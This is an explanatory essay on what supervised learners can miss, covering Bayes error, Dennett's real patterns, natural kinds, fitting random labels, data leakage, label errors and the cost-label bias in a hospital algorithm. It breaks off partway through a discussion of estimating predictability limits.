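# What supervised learners can miss, and what their features represent

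## Labels, patterns and natural kinds

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples that come with answers. A hospital might supply X-rays with their diagnoses, or a mail provider might supply messages that its users have marked as spam, and the program adjusts itself until its answers match the ones supplied. The answer that comes with an example is its *label*. The *category* is the real-world grouping that the label is meant to stand for, such as pneumonia or spam. Labels come from people, records and instruments, all of which can be wrong, so a program can match the labels without having learned the category.

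Whether a successful program has discovered something about the world depends partly on statistics and partly on what makes a grouping real, which philosophers have debated since long before computers existed.

### A learner with two weights

Suppose an assayer has a tray of yellowish grains, some gold and some pyrite (fool's gold), and wants a program that can tell them apart from photographs. For each grain, the program receives one number as *input*, a score x for how yellow the grain looks. The assayer tests each grain chemically and records the label y, which is 1 for gold and 0 for pyrite.

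The program computes z = wx + b and turns z into a probability that the grain is gold, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The adjustable numbers w and b are its *weights*. Both start at 0, so p is 0.5 for every grain. Training uses a *loss*, which measures how badly an answer fits its label. A common choice is −ln p for a gold grain and −ln(1 − p) for a pyrite grain. A gold grain with x = 2 therefore starts with a loss of 0.693.

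*Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the program calculates the slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For this loss the slopes are (p − y)x for w and (p − y) for b, here −1 and −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 0.1 and b becomes 0.05. The probability for the same grain rises to 0.562 and its loss falls to 0.576. Training repeats this many times over all the grains. A neural network uses many layers of such arithmetic and may have billions of weights instead of two, but the procedure is broadly the same.

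A learner's *model class* is the set of functions it can represent. Here it is a family of S-shaped curves, one for each pair of values of w and b. The *training error* is the share of training grains that the finished program gets wrong, and the *held-out error* is the share it gets wrong among grains kept out of training (held-out accuracy is the remainder). A program that only stored the label of each training grain would have a training error of zero but no basis for judging a new grain. Lecturers at the University of Arizona stress that test examples must never enter the training set.

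Suppose that pyrite scores cluster around 0 and gold scores around 2, each in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two minerals are equally common. The lowest possible held-out error is then about 15.9 per cent, achieved by calling a grain gold when its score x exceeds 1. The weights w = 2 and b = −2 produce exactly that rule, and with enough grains gradient descent will end up close to them. Further training cannot lower the error because grains with the same score, such as 1.2, can be either gold or pyrite, and the score alone cannot separate them.

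Statisticians call this floor the Bayes error. Hladká and Holub (2021), in *Remarks on Bayes classifier and Bayes error*, ask their students whether a really optimal classifier could always reach zero test error, and the answer is no. The formula in DataEval's *Bayes Error Rate*, a page of software documentation, comes to this:

lowest error = E_X[1 − max_i P(Y = i | X)]

The unavoidable error on an input is 1 minus the probability of its most likely label. The average of this error over all inputs is the floor, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. Engineers estimate the floor to find out whether a target, such as 80 per cent accuracy, is attainable from the images they have.

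The error floor depends on the inputs and labels as well as the grains, so "unpredictable" always means unpredictable from these inputs, as judged by these labels. If the assayer also measures each grain's density, the floor drops almost to zero, because gold is nearly four times as dense as pyrite. If the assayer records the wrong mineral for a random 5 per cent of grains, a program that identifies every mineral correctly will still be marked wrong on those grains.

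### Real patterns

The grains on the tray are a *sample*. The wider source from which the assayer drew them, perhaps the output of one mine, is the *population*. A dependence between inputs and labels is a *real pattern* if it holds in the population, meaning that the probability that a grain is gold varies with x. A sample will usually also show regularities that do not hold in the population. With twenty grains and a few hundred measurements on each, at least one measurement will track the label fairly well by chance, and that regularity will not appear in the next tray.

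This definition is relative to a population. If the assayer always photographs gold in the morning and pyrite in the afternoon, the light in the picture predicts the label on every tray she prepares. That pattern is real in her population, but it doesn't hold in the next laboratory. A *feature* is a quantity that a trained network computes from its input and can use for its answer. A *shortcut* is a feature, such as the light here, that predicts the label in the sample but fails where conditions change.

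The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "real pattern" in asking a different question, whether beliefs are real. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) begins with a simpler case, six printed frames of 900 dots each, all produced by one program. The program filled each row with ten black dots, ten white, ten black and so on, which gives five black squares side by side, and then corrupted some of the dots. According to reading notes on an anthology by Bedau and Humphreys, the noise ranged from 1 per cent in the cleanest frame to 50 per cent in the noisiest.

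Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits if the frame is clean. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, on which a series is random if nothing shorter than the full list will reproduce it. Data contain a real pattern if some shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Dennett does not calculate the savings, but they follow from a standard formula. If a fraction q of the dots is wrong, an ideal code for the exceptions needs about 900 × H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). That is about 73 bits at 1 per cent noise, 422 at 10 per cent and 730 at 25 per cent. At 50 per cent the exceptions take the full 900 bits, so the frame no longer contains a pattern.

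Naming the frames A to F and sending a letter for each would not work as a general system. As Dennett points out, such a system would need a name for every possible frame, and there are so many of these that a name would also take 900 bits. The program that stores its training labels one by one has the same problem, because its table is as long as the list it was meant to shorten.

For labelled data this account and the population definition nearly coincide. Imagine sending someone the labels when they already have the inputs. If the labels depend on the inputs, the sender can exploit the dependence and spend fewer bits per label on average, and if there is no dependence there is no saving. In the example each label costs one bit without the yellowness score and about half a bit with it. (The loss above, with logarithms to base 2, is this very cost, so gradient descent is in effect a search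 for a shorter description of the labels.)

Dennett's definition does differ from the other in that it applies to the data in hand rather than to their source. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of Dennett's book of that name, notes that the task is easier when the aim is to reproduce a statistical ensemble. No code will shorten a particular run of coin tosses, but anyone with a coin can produce more runs like it. McAllister reads Dennett as using projectability as a second criterion, alongside economy of description. Projectability roughly means that the pattern carries over to new cases, so this reading brings the two definitions much closer.

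A pattern can also be present but very hard to see. The squares in the frame with 10 per cent noise are obvious to the eye, but Dennett notes that if the same 900 bits were written as base-16 digits, one would struggle to tell them from a random string. He also imagines two people who bet on the next dot. Jones uses the plain pattern of squares in a frame where, according to the same reading notes, a third of the dots are wrong, and he sets his odds to allow for that. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones takes for noise, and allows for errors of only 5 per cent. Both do better than chance and get rich, and on Dennett's view both patterns are real. But Jones's error rate is far above the lowest possible one, and he could not learn this from his own record of wins and losses.

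A real pattern also doesn't reveal what produced it. The frames came from a program with the perfect squares written into it, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that talk of beliefs must likewise correspond to structures in the brain. Dennett disagreed, arguing that very many small causes can together produce the same visible order without any such structure.

### Natural kinds

A *natural kind* is a grouping whose members share many properties for a common reason, so that membership supports further inferences. Gold is an example. Someone who learns that a lump is gold can infer its density, its melting point, how it conducts electricity and that it will not rust, and can expect the next lump to share properties that nobody has measured yet. A kitchen scale can identify objects weighing under a kilogram without error, but someone who learns that an object is in this group can infer almost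 nothing else about it. *Natural Kinds* (Khalidi, 2023) makes the same contrast with beryllium. Knowing that something is beryllium lets us infer that it melts at 1560 K, while knowing that it has a mass of 1 kg supports only trivial inferences, such as that its mass is less than 2 kg.

The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill, who observed in 1843 that we recognise water by a few of its properties and can then affirm "innumerable other properties" of it. He contrasted water with white things, which share only their whiteness and whatever follows from it. According to Magnus (2015), in *John Stuart Mill on Taxonomy and Natural Kinds*, Mill took it as a law of nature that the properties of a kind occur together, and did not think that any cause held them together.

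In 1969, W. V. Quine approached kinds by asking what makes an observation support a generalisation. He started from a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but nobody expects emeralds examined after that date to be blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), Quine answered that two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, and that induction depends on this sort of similarity. Evolution has probably given humans a sense of similarity that roughly fits the world, and science then corrects it. Quine's own example is colour, a similarity that seems deep to people but isn't. His standard is broad, though, because it counts positively charged objects as a kind, which groups a uranium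 nucleus with a positively charged balloon.

Richard Boyd supplied the stricter account that many philosophers of science now start from. A kind, for him, is a cluster of properties that keep turning up together because some mechanism makes departures from the cluster unlikely to last. Biological species are his model case. Interbreeding and a shared way of life keep the members of a species similar, and extreme variants, such as humans far above normal height, tend to die early and leave few descendants. No single property is indispensable, and the edges of the kind may be vague. (Gold is tidier: a gold atom has 79 protons, and no atom has seventy-nine and a half.)

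Boyd's claim that a mechanism holds a kind's properties together has drawn objections. Khalidi points out that an electron has no internal mechanism that holds its mass, charge and spin together. Different mechanisms can also produce what appears to be a single kind. For example, chromosomes determine sex in humans, while in many reptiles temperature often does. Boyd eventually allowed for kinds without such a mechanism, and Khalidi requires only that the properties be causally connected in some way. The "common reason" in the definition above is compatible with either view.

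Conventionalists doubt that nature draws these lines. The weaker version of their view holds that our classifications probably miss whatever divisions nature has, and the stronger version holds that nature has none. In 1887 the critic M. H. Towry wrote of the class of white things and the class of horses, "We made both." Magnus thinks Mill could readily have replied that if phosphorus were no more real a grouping than phosphorus-or-sandwiches, a chemist would have no better reason to generalise about one than the other. A conventionalist can accept that some categories work better than others and still ask whom they work better for. Franklin-Hall's *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* describes the dispute as a disagreement over whether the facts about which kinds are natural hold independently of our aims and capacities. Her proposal sides with the anti-realists, but it identifies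 natural kinds with categories that would serve a wide range of agents quite unlike us. We can judge a classifier without settling much of this dispute, because we can check whether a category supports further inferences.

Categories that people invented can also support such inferences. Marriage is a convention, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that married and unmarried men in many societies differ in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment.

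### Three claims that need separate evidence

Suppose the assayer's program reaches 99 per cent held-out accuracy after some improvements to the camera. If we say it has discovered gold, we could mean that the labels can be predicted from the inputs, that the category is a natural kind, or that the network's features are the properties that make something a member of the category.

Held-out accuracy measures how well a model predicts the label on new examples. Whether the category is a natural kind depends on what else its members share, so the evidence has to come from properties other than the label. Intelligence testing raises the same problem. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that if "intelligence" just means whatever an IQ test measures, the test cannot fail, but it also provides no information about a trait beyond the test. Claims about features concern what the network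 computes on the way to its answer, and two networks with equal accuracy may compute quite different things.

A kitchen scale's reading perfectly predicts the label "under a kilogram", and weight is what defines that category, but things under a kilogram are not a natural kind. Gold is a natural kind if anything is, and the program identifies it well in photographs of grains. But the program relies on yellowness, which does not make anything gold (having 79 protons does), so it would misclassify a gilded pebble. If the assayer photographed sealed crates from the outside, gold would still be a natural kind, but the labels would be unpredictable. Only the inference from features to prediction is nearly safe, since a network that somehow computed the number of protons would predict the labels correctly, provided the labels were right. The inference from prediction to natural kind is much less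 secure, and the dispute over predicting sex from brain scans is about that inference.

We can ask three questions about a supervised learner. Can it miss a real pattern? How does fitting labels differ from discovering a natural kind? Do the features it learns reflect the category, or only the training sample?

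## How a learner fits whatever labels it is given

A program that answers every training example correctly may still have found no pattern. If it has enough adjustable weights for the number of examples, it could have matched any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss. Its success with the real labels is then no evidence that those labels depend on the inputs.

### Forty scans and a coin

Suppose a researcher has brain scans of 40 people, some with a disorder and some without, and takes 1,000 independent measurements from each scan. Her program works like the assayer's, but with a weight for each measurement. It multiplies every measurement by its weight, adds the results, and outputs "disorder" if the total is positive and "healthy" if it is negative. Each scan is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and the points where the total is zero form a *hyperplane*, which divides that space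 as a straight line divides a sheet of paper. A labelling is *separable* if some hyperplane has all the "disorder" points on one side and all the "healthy" points on the other.

Write +1 for disorder and −1 for healthy. The program will be right about all 40 people if the total for each scan equals its label, which gives 40 equations:

Xw = y

Here X is the table of measurements, with one row per scan, w is the list of 1,000 weights and y is the list of labels. Forty equations in 1,000 unknowns have a solution for every possible y, as long as no row of X is a weighted sum of the other rows. If the measurements are independent and on a continuous scale, the probability of such a row is zero. More generally, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) point out in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a linear model with at least as many inputs as examples can fit any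 labelling.

An example with two scans and two measurements per scan shows why. If the first scan reads (1, 2) and the second reads (3, 1), the weights (−0.6, 0.8) give totals of +1 and −1, which fit the labels when only the first person has the disorder. The weights (0.6, −0.8) fit when only the second person has it, and (0.2, 0.4) fit when both do.

The researcher's program can fit any of the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) ways to label 40 scans. If she replaced each person's diagnosis with the result of a coin toss, the program could still reach a training error of zero.

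In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how far this freedom extends. For N points in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

The formula holds for points in *general position*, meaning that in any group of d or fewer points, none is a weighted sum of the others. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls this a rather weak condition. If the points don't meet it, fewer labellings are separable, as *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes.

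*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retraces Cover's argument, which adds the points one at a time. If some hyperplane separates a labelling of the first N points and also passes through the new point, tilting it slightly can give the new point either label, so the old labelling yields two new ones. If no separating hyperplane passes through the new point, its label is forced and the old labelling yields only one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N, d − 1) of the labellings yield two, and therefore C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

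When N is no larger than d, all 2ᴺ labellings are separable. When N is exactly 2d, half of them are. For example, four points in a plane have 16 labellings, and a line through the origin can separate 2 × (1 + 3) = 8. With 1,000 measurements, the halfway mark is at 2,000 scans, and the share of separable labellings drops abruptly around it. In high dimensions, this drop approaches a step function (*Machine learning with neural networks*, 2019). By Cover's formula, all but about one labelling in a million are separable at 1,800 scans, but only about one in 100,000 is separable at 2,200.

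This count determines how much evidence a perfect fit provides. If the researcher took ten measurements from each of her 40 scans, a hyperplane through the origin could separate roughly one in 1,900 labellings made by coin toss, so a perfect fit to the diagnoses would be hard to attribute to chance. With 20 measurements, it could separate half of the labellings, and with 40 or more, all of them.

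### Neural networks on random labels

Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, so we might expect them to have the same freedom. But suitable weights can exist without gradient descent ever finding them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by experiment. They took standard image-recognition networks, replaced the label of every training image with one drawn at random, and trained with the same settings as before. They used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. These are their results for two versions of a network design called Inception, in per cent:

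| Images | Training labels | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | true | 100 | 85.75 |
| CIFAR10 | random | 100 | 9.78 |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on new images than guessing, which would score 10 per cent on CIFAR10 and 0.1 per cent on ImageNet. On CIFAR10, neither the training score nor the training time revealed this, since training took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks even fitted images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the held-out error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as the random share grew. So a network can learn from the pattern that remains in the labels while memorising the random ones.

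Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples with d inputs each. In their construction, the network first reduces each example to a single number. It then has one unit for each example, which outputs zero until that number passes a threshold just below the example's own value. We can choose the units' weights one at a time, from the lowest threshold to the highest, so that each makes the output right for its own example. This doesn't change the output for earlier examples, because the new unit is zero for them. The cropped CIFAR10 images have 2,352 inputs each, so 102,352 weights would be enough to fit any labelling of the training set, and the small Inception network has 1,649,402.

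The networks in the table were trained without *regularisation*, which covers measures meant to stop a learner from fitting chance patterns in its sample. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and data augmentation adds cropped or otherwise altered copies of the images. Together, the three raised held-out accuracy on ImageNet with true labels from 59.80 to 77.84 per cent. But with dropout and weight decay on, the network still reached 91.18 per cent training accuracy on random labels. One exception was AlexNet, an older design, which failed to fit random CIFAR10 labels once weight decay was on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good performance on new examples.

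This result undermined a standard argument for trusting a learner. According to that argument, if a model class is too small to fit random labels, a good fit to real ones is unlikely to be luck, and held-out error should be close to training error. This reasoning works for the researcher with ten measurements, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it cannot account for the success of neural networks. If their effective model class were simple, their training error on random labels would have been high. It was near zero, so the class is not simple, yet the same networks do well on new images after training on real labels.

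Networks must memorise random labels, but this doesn't show that they memorise real ones in the same way. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared the two kinds of training in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. In one experiment, they trained a small network from 100 random starts, with a single pass through the data each time. With real labels, the network got many images right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. With random labels, the images differed much less in difficulty. If the network stored examples one by one, they should all be about equally hard to learn, so the easy images suggest that it was using patterns that many images share.

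Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20 and 80 per cent of the training images and found that the network learned the shared pattern before the noise. Held-out accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. They also found that dropout could greatly slow the fitting of random labels with little loss of held-out accuracy on real ones. This qualifies the earlier result, since regularisation that does not prevent memorisation may still slow it.

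In these experiments, which used small networks and simple images, "memorisation" means whatever networks do when they train on noise. Memorising may not be so separate from learning patterns that apply to new examples. According to *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025), later studies found that memorising does not necessarily harm performance on new examples, and one found that high test accuracy requires some of it. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels also teaches a network something about the images themselves. Still, the final training accuracy would be 100 per cent, or close to it, with either real or random labels, so it alone would not show which were used.

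### Exposing the absence of a pattern

The obvious remedy is to test the program on held-out data. A program that has fitted 30 coin tosses will be right about half the time on the next ten. But with only ten test cases, a program that guesses will get at least eight right about 5.5 per cent of the time. If the researcher tries ten programs whose guesses are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 43 per cent.

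A *permutation test* measures how easily luck could have produced a score. The researcher first obtains a held-out score with the real diagnoses. She then shuffles the diagnoses among the 40 people, which destroys any link with the scans, reruns the whole procedure and notes the new score. She does this m times. If b of the shuffled runs score at least as well as the real one, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

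The added 1s count the real labelling, because if the diagnoses were unrelated to the scans, it would be as likely as any shuffled one to score highest. Suppose she divides the scans into five groups, holds out each group in turn, and gets 28 of the 40 people right. She runs 999 shuffles, and 19 of them do as well or better. Then p = (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.02, so if the diagnoses were unrelated to the scans, she would see a result this extreme at most 2 per cent of the time.

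If she made the mistake of using training accuracy as her score, every shuffled run would reach 100 per cent just as the real one did. Then b would be 999 and p would be 1, which is the right verdict on a perfect training fit with 1,000 measurements. The random-label experiments are a relative of this test, and Zhang and colleagues present them as one. (Researchers also use random labels as a control for *probes*, small classifiers that test what information a network's internal activity holds.)

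A small p is evidence that the inputs and labels depend on each other in some way. A large p is weaker evidence that they are independent, because 40 scans may be too few to reveal a dependence.

Held-out data protect only against patterns they don't contain. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define *leakage* as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the label created by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The held-out score is then too high, because the relationship will not exist in the cases the scientific claim is about.

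Choosing measurements before setting aside the test data can easily cause leakage. Suppose the researcher keeps the ten of her 1,000 measurements that correlate best with the labels across all 40 people, then sets ten people aside for testing. Even if the labels are coin tosses, the best of 1,000 unrelated measurements will typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with them in a sample of 40. She chose her ten partly because they match the labels of the people she later tests on, so the program will seem to predict coin tosses. A permutation test will reveal this only if she chooses the measurements again after each shuffle.

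Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Some are elementary, such as having no test set or leaving duplicates in both the training and test sets. Others take knowledge of the subject to spot. One study of high blood pressure included the patient's use of blood-pressure drugs among its model's inputs, which makes the diagnosis trivial. A study on predicting autism left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Another study, which claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, had images of the same patients in both sets.

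A permutation test can also give a misleadingly small p if it ignores which scans come from the same patient. Suppose the 40 scans come from 20 people, two scans each, and the program has learned only to recognise individual brains. It can score very well by giving each scan the diagnosis of the same person's other scan. If the researcher shuffles the labels scan by scan, a person's two scans will often get different labels, so this method stops working, the shuffled scores drop to about chance, and p is small. If she shuffles person by person, both scans still share a label, so the method works just as well on shuffled labels and p is large, as it should be.

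The survey by Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, that had documented such errors in 294 papers. The two researchers' online list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers by May 2024. One review of studies in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. These figures can't be used to estimate a rate for science as a whole, because they come only from fields where someone looked for errors and found them. The total is probably too low, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

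Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses themselves in one field, civil war prediction. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, the same kind of program as the assayer's but with more inputs. All of these papers had leakage. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

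### Labels that carry a different pattern

A learner can pass all of these tests and still learn the wrong thing. Suppose the assayer's chemical test fails on very small gold flakes, which make up a tenth of all grains, so she records them as pyrite. A program that identifies every mineral correctly will have a held-out accuracy of 90 per cent. A program that reproduces the chemical test's results, including its mistakes, will score 100 per cent but misidentify one grain in ten. If the assayer goes by held-out accuracy, she will choose the second program. It will also pass the permutation test, and she will find no leakage, because her labels really do depend on her inputs.

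Held-out accuracy estimates P(f(X) = label), where f(X) is the program's answer, but the assayer cares about P(f(X) = mineral). If label and mineral disagree on a share e of the grains, the two probabilities can differ by as much as e. More data from the same source won't reveal the difference, because the held-out labels have the same fault as the training labels.

Wrong labels are common even in the test sets that researchers use to rank image classifiers. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They used a trained model's predictions to flag examples whose labels looked doubtful, then showed flagged examples to five paid workers each. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged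 labels were errors. They estimated that the average error rate was at least 3.3 per cent, with a range from 0.15 per cent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10 per cent for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. For ImageNet, they estimated 2,916 errors among 50,000 labels, or about 6 per cent.

That was a lower bound, since the workers saw only examples that the model had flagged. When experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet, they also found problems with 16 per cent of the images that the model had not flagged, which brought the estimate for the whole set close to 20 per cent. In more than half of those cases, however, the experts judged that both the given label and an alternative fitted the image. Only 3.2 per cent of the unflagged images had a clearly better single label. Much of the 20 per cent therefore comes from allowing only one label per image rather than from careless labelling.

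It matters whether labelling mistakes follow a pattern, because a network can learn the pattern. An image of a tiger, for example, is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player". Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 networks on the mislabelled images for which the workers had agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels but 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, which is much smaller, ranked last on the original labels and first on the corrected ones.

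Part of this reversal is automatic, because a network cannot match both the original label and the correction when they differ. The more often it matches the original labels on such images, the fewer corrections it can match. The comparison may also favour ResNet-18, because ResNet-50, a close relative, flagged the doubtful images and proposed the corrections. Neither point fully explains why the larger networks repeated the labellers' mistakes more often on images outside their training set. Northcutt and colleagues do not settle the cause. The networks may have learned the mistakes from the training labels, or their developers may have tuned them against the flawed test labels.

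Correcting the labels hardly changed the model rankings on the full ImageNet test set, because only 2.9 per cent of the images had correctable label errors. Northcutt and colleagues then simulated noisier data by removing correctly labelled images at random. When the share of images with correctable errors reached about 9 per cent, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, although ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original ones.

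A label can also be perfectly accurate and still measure something other than the category. Many American health systems use commercial programs to find the patients who most need extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one such program using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The program's inputs were a year of insurance claims, excluding race, and its label was the patient's total medical cost the following year. The hospital was interested in illness, and cost was a stand-in for it.

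The program predicted costs with little sign of bias. Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have similar costs: $5,147 and $4,995 a year at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5 per cent. Their health differed much more. At the score above which the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses is also a stand-in for health, but laboratory results showed the same pattern. Black patients had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure and worse anaemia than White patients with the same score.

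The two findings are consistent because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues cite distrust, discrimination, and barriers such as transport and work as likely reasons. A program that predicts cost accurately must therefore give Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients. To measure the effect, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of enrolled patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

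Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new programs on the hospital's data with different labels, and tested them on a held-out third of the patients. The program trained on cost did best when judged on cost. The 3 per cent of patients it ranked highest accounted for 16.5 per cent of all costs, against 12.1 per cent for the top 3 per cent under a program trained on the number of active chronic conditions. But the cost program's top group accounted for only 10.5 per cent of active chronic conditions, against 14.8 per cent for the other program's. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the cost program's top group and 26.7 per cent of the other's. Because each program did better on the label it was trained on, comparing held-out scores could not show which label to use.

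Cost had merits as a label. Insurers record it reliably, sicker people cost more on average, and the Society of Actuaries had used it to judge the ten most widely used programs of this type. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. It measured 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company to replace the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

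## Real patterns missed for want of data

A learner with too few examples can miss a real pattern even when the labels are accurate and mark the right category. It may learn a rule that fails on new cases, or do no better than guessing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that no pattern exists.

### Why examples are never enough by themselves

Suppose the assayer stops using photographs and instead checks whether each grain is yellow, heavy for its size, and soft. She records the answers in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, which gives eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111. Suppose also that the three answers together determine which mineral the grain is. Her tray holds grains with five of the eight inputs. Those with 010 and 111 are gold, and those with 000, 001 and 100 are pyrite.

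She has no grains with 011, 101 or 110. Each of these inputs could go with either mineral, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to complete the list. One program uses the rule that heavy grains are gold, which fits all five known labels. It predicts gold, pyrite and gold for the missing inputs. A contrary program predicts pyrite, gold and pyrite. The table shows how many of the three predictions each program gets wrong, with G for gold and P for pyrite.

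| True labels of 011, 101, 110 | Errors by "heavy means gold" | Errors by the contrary program |
|---|---|---|
| P P P | 2 | 1 |
| P P G | 1 | 2 |
| P G P | 3 | 0 |
| P G G | 2 | 1 |
| G P P | 1 | 2 |
| G P G | 0 | 3 |
| G G P | 2 | 1 |
| G G G | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

If all eight completions are equally likely, both programs have an expected error of one half. So does every other program, because whichever mineral it predicts for an input, the prediction is right in four completions and wrong in the other four.

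In the 1990s Wolpert and Schaffer proved general versions of this result, the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which also cover labels that are partly random. The theorems count errors only on inputs outside the sample. Wolpert took them to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On that reading, choosing the method that does best on held-out data is no more justified than choosing the one that does worst.

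Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object to weighting the eight completions equally. To do so is the same as deciding each missing label by a fair coin toss. Whatever the five known labels were, 011 would still be gold with probability one half, so knowing them could not help. To weight the completions equally is therefore to assume that learning is impossible. The theorem follows from that assumption, but so does the failure of any program to predict the coin tosses that replaced the 40 diagnoses, and nobody takes that failure as a reason to distrust learning in general.

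Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no program can learn from data alone in every possible situation. Each one has to favour some completions over others, a preference called its *inductive bias*. But many standard programs take two inputs, the data and a model class chosen by the user. If the assayer specifies that a single test determines the mineral, there are six candidate rules (two for each test), and only "heavy means gold" fits her five labels. If she allows all 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, eight of them fit and the program has no basis for choosing among them. One of the eight is "gold if heavy and either both yellow and soft or neither yellow nor soft", which would make all three missing inputs pyrite.

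Learning theory can then guarantee that, for suitable model classes and large enough samples, the rule with the fewest training errors will do nearly as well on new cases as the best rule in the class. This is a reason to prefer that rule to the one with the most training errors, but not a reason to believe that the class contains a good rule. The assayer needs some knowledge of chemistry to judge that.

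### How many examples a pattern needs

A learner whose model class contains the right rule can still have too few examples to find it. Dennett's account of patterns as shorter descriptions gives a rough idea of how many it needs, because the description has to include the rule itself. Suppose each label is a number equal to a real pattern plus bell-curve noise, and the pattern takes 20 bits more to state than "predict the average every time". Stating the pattern shortens the description of each label by about ½ log₂(1 + s²/n²) bits, where s and n are the standard deviations of the pattern and the noise. If the two are equal, the saving is half a bit per example, so it takes 40 examples to offset the extra 20 bits. If the noise is ten times as large as the pattern, the saving is only 0.007 bits per example, and it takes about 2,800 examples.

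Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, used the same reasoning to ask when a formula can be recovered from noisy data. They generated data from known formulas and had a program search for the formula that gave the shortest description. With 100 data points from one formula and little noise, no other formula gave a shorter description than the true one. Once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.6, other formulas gave shorter descriptions for some of the datasets, and above 2 they did so for virtually all of them. With still more noise, most of the formulas the program found were trivial or very simple, such as a constant.

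Beyond this threshold, no method can pick out the true formula from the data alone. The threshold rises roughly with the square root of the number of data points, so four times as many points allow up to twice the noise. It also depends on how plausible the formula was beforehand. A physicist with independent reasons to expect the formula might still recognise it in data where the search program would choose a constant.

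When the noise was very high, missing the formula made predictions only slightly worse, because even the true formula would have left almost all of the error. Predictions were worst, relative to the best possible, near the threshold, where the program recovered the formula from some datasets but not others.

### Estimating how much a learner has missed

With real data, researchers know neither the true relationship nor the amount of noise. But *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) uses a program's score to derive a minimum for how predictable something is, even if the program failed to predict it.

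They measure success by R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the labels. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting the average every time scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. R²_OOS is a program's score on held-out ("out-of-sample") data, and R²\* is the score of someone who knows the true relationship exactly. R²\* minus R²_OOS measures how much the program has missed.

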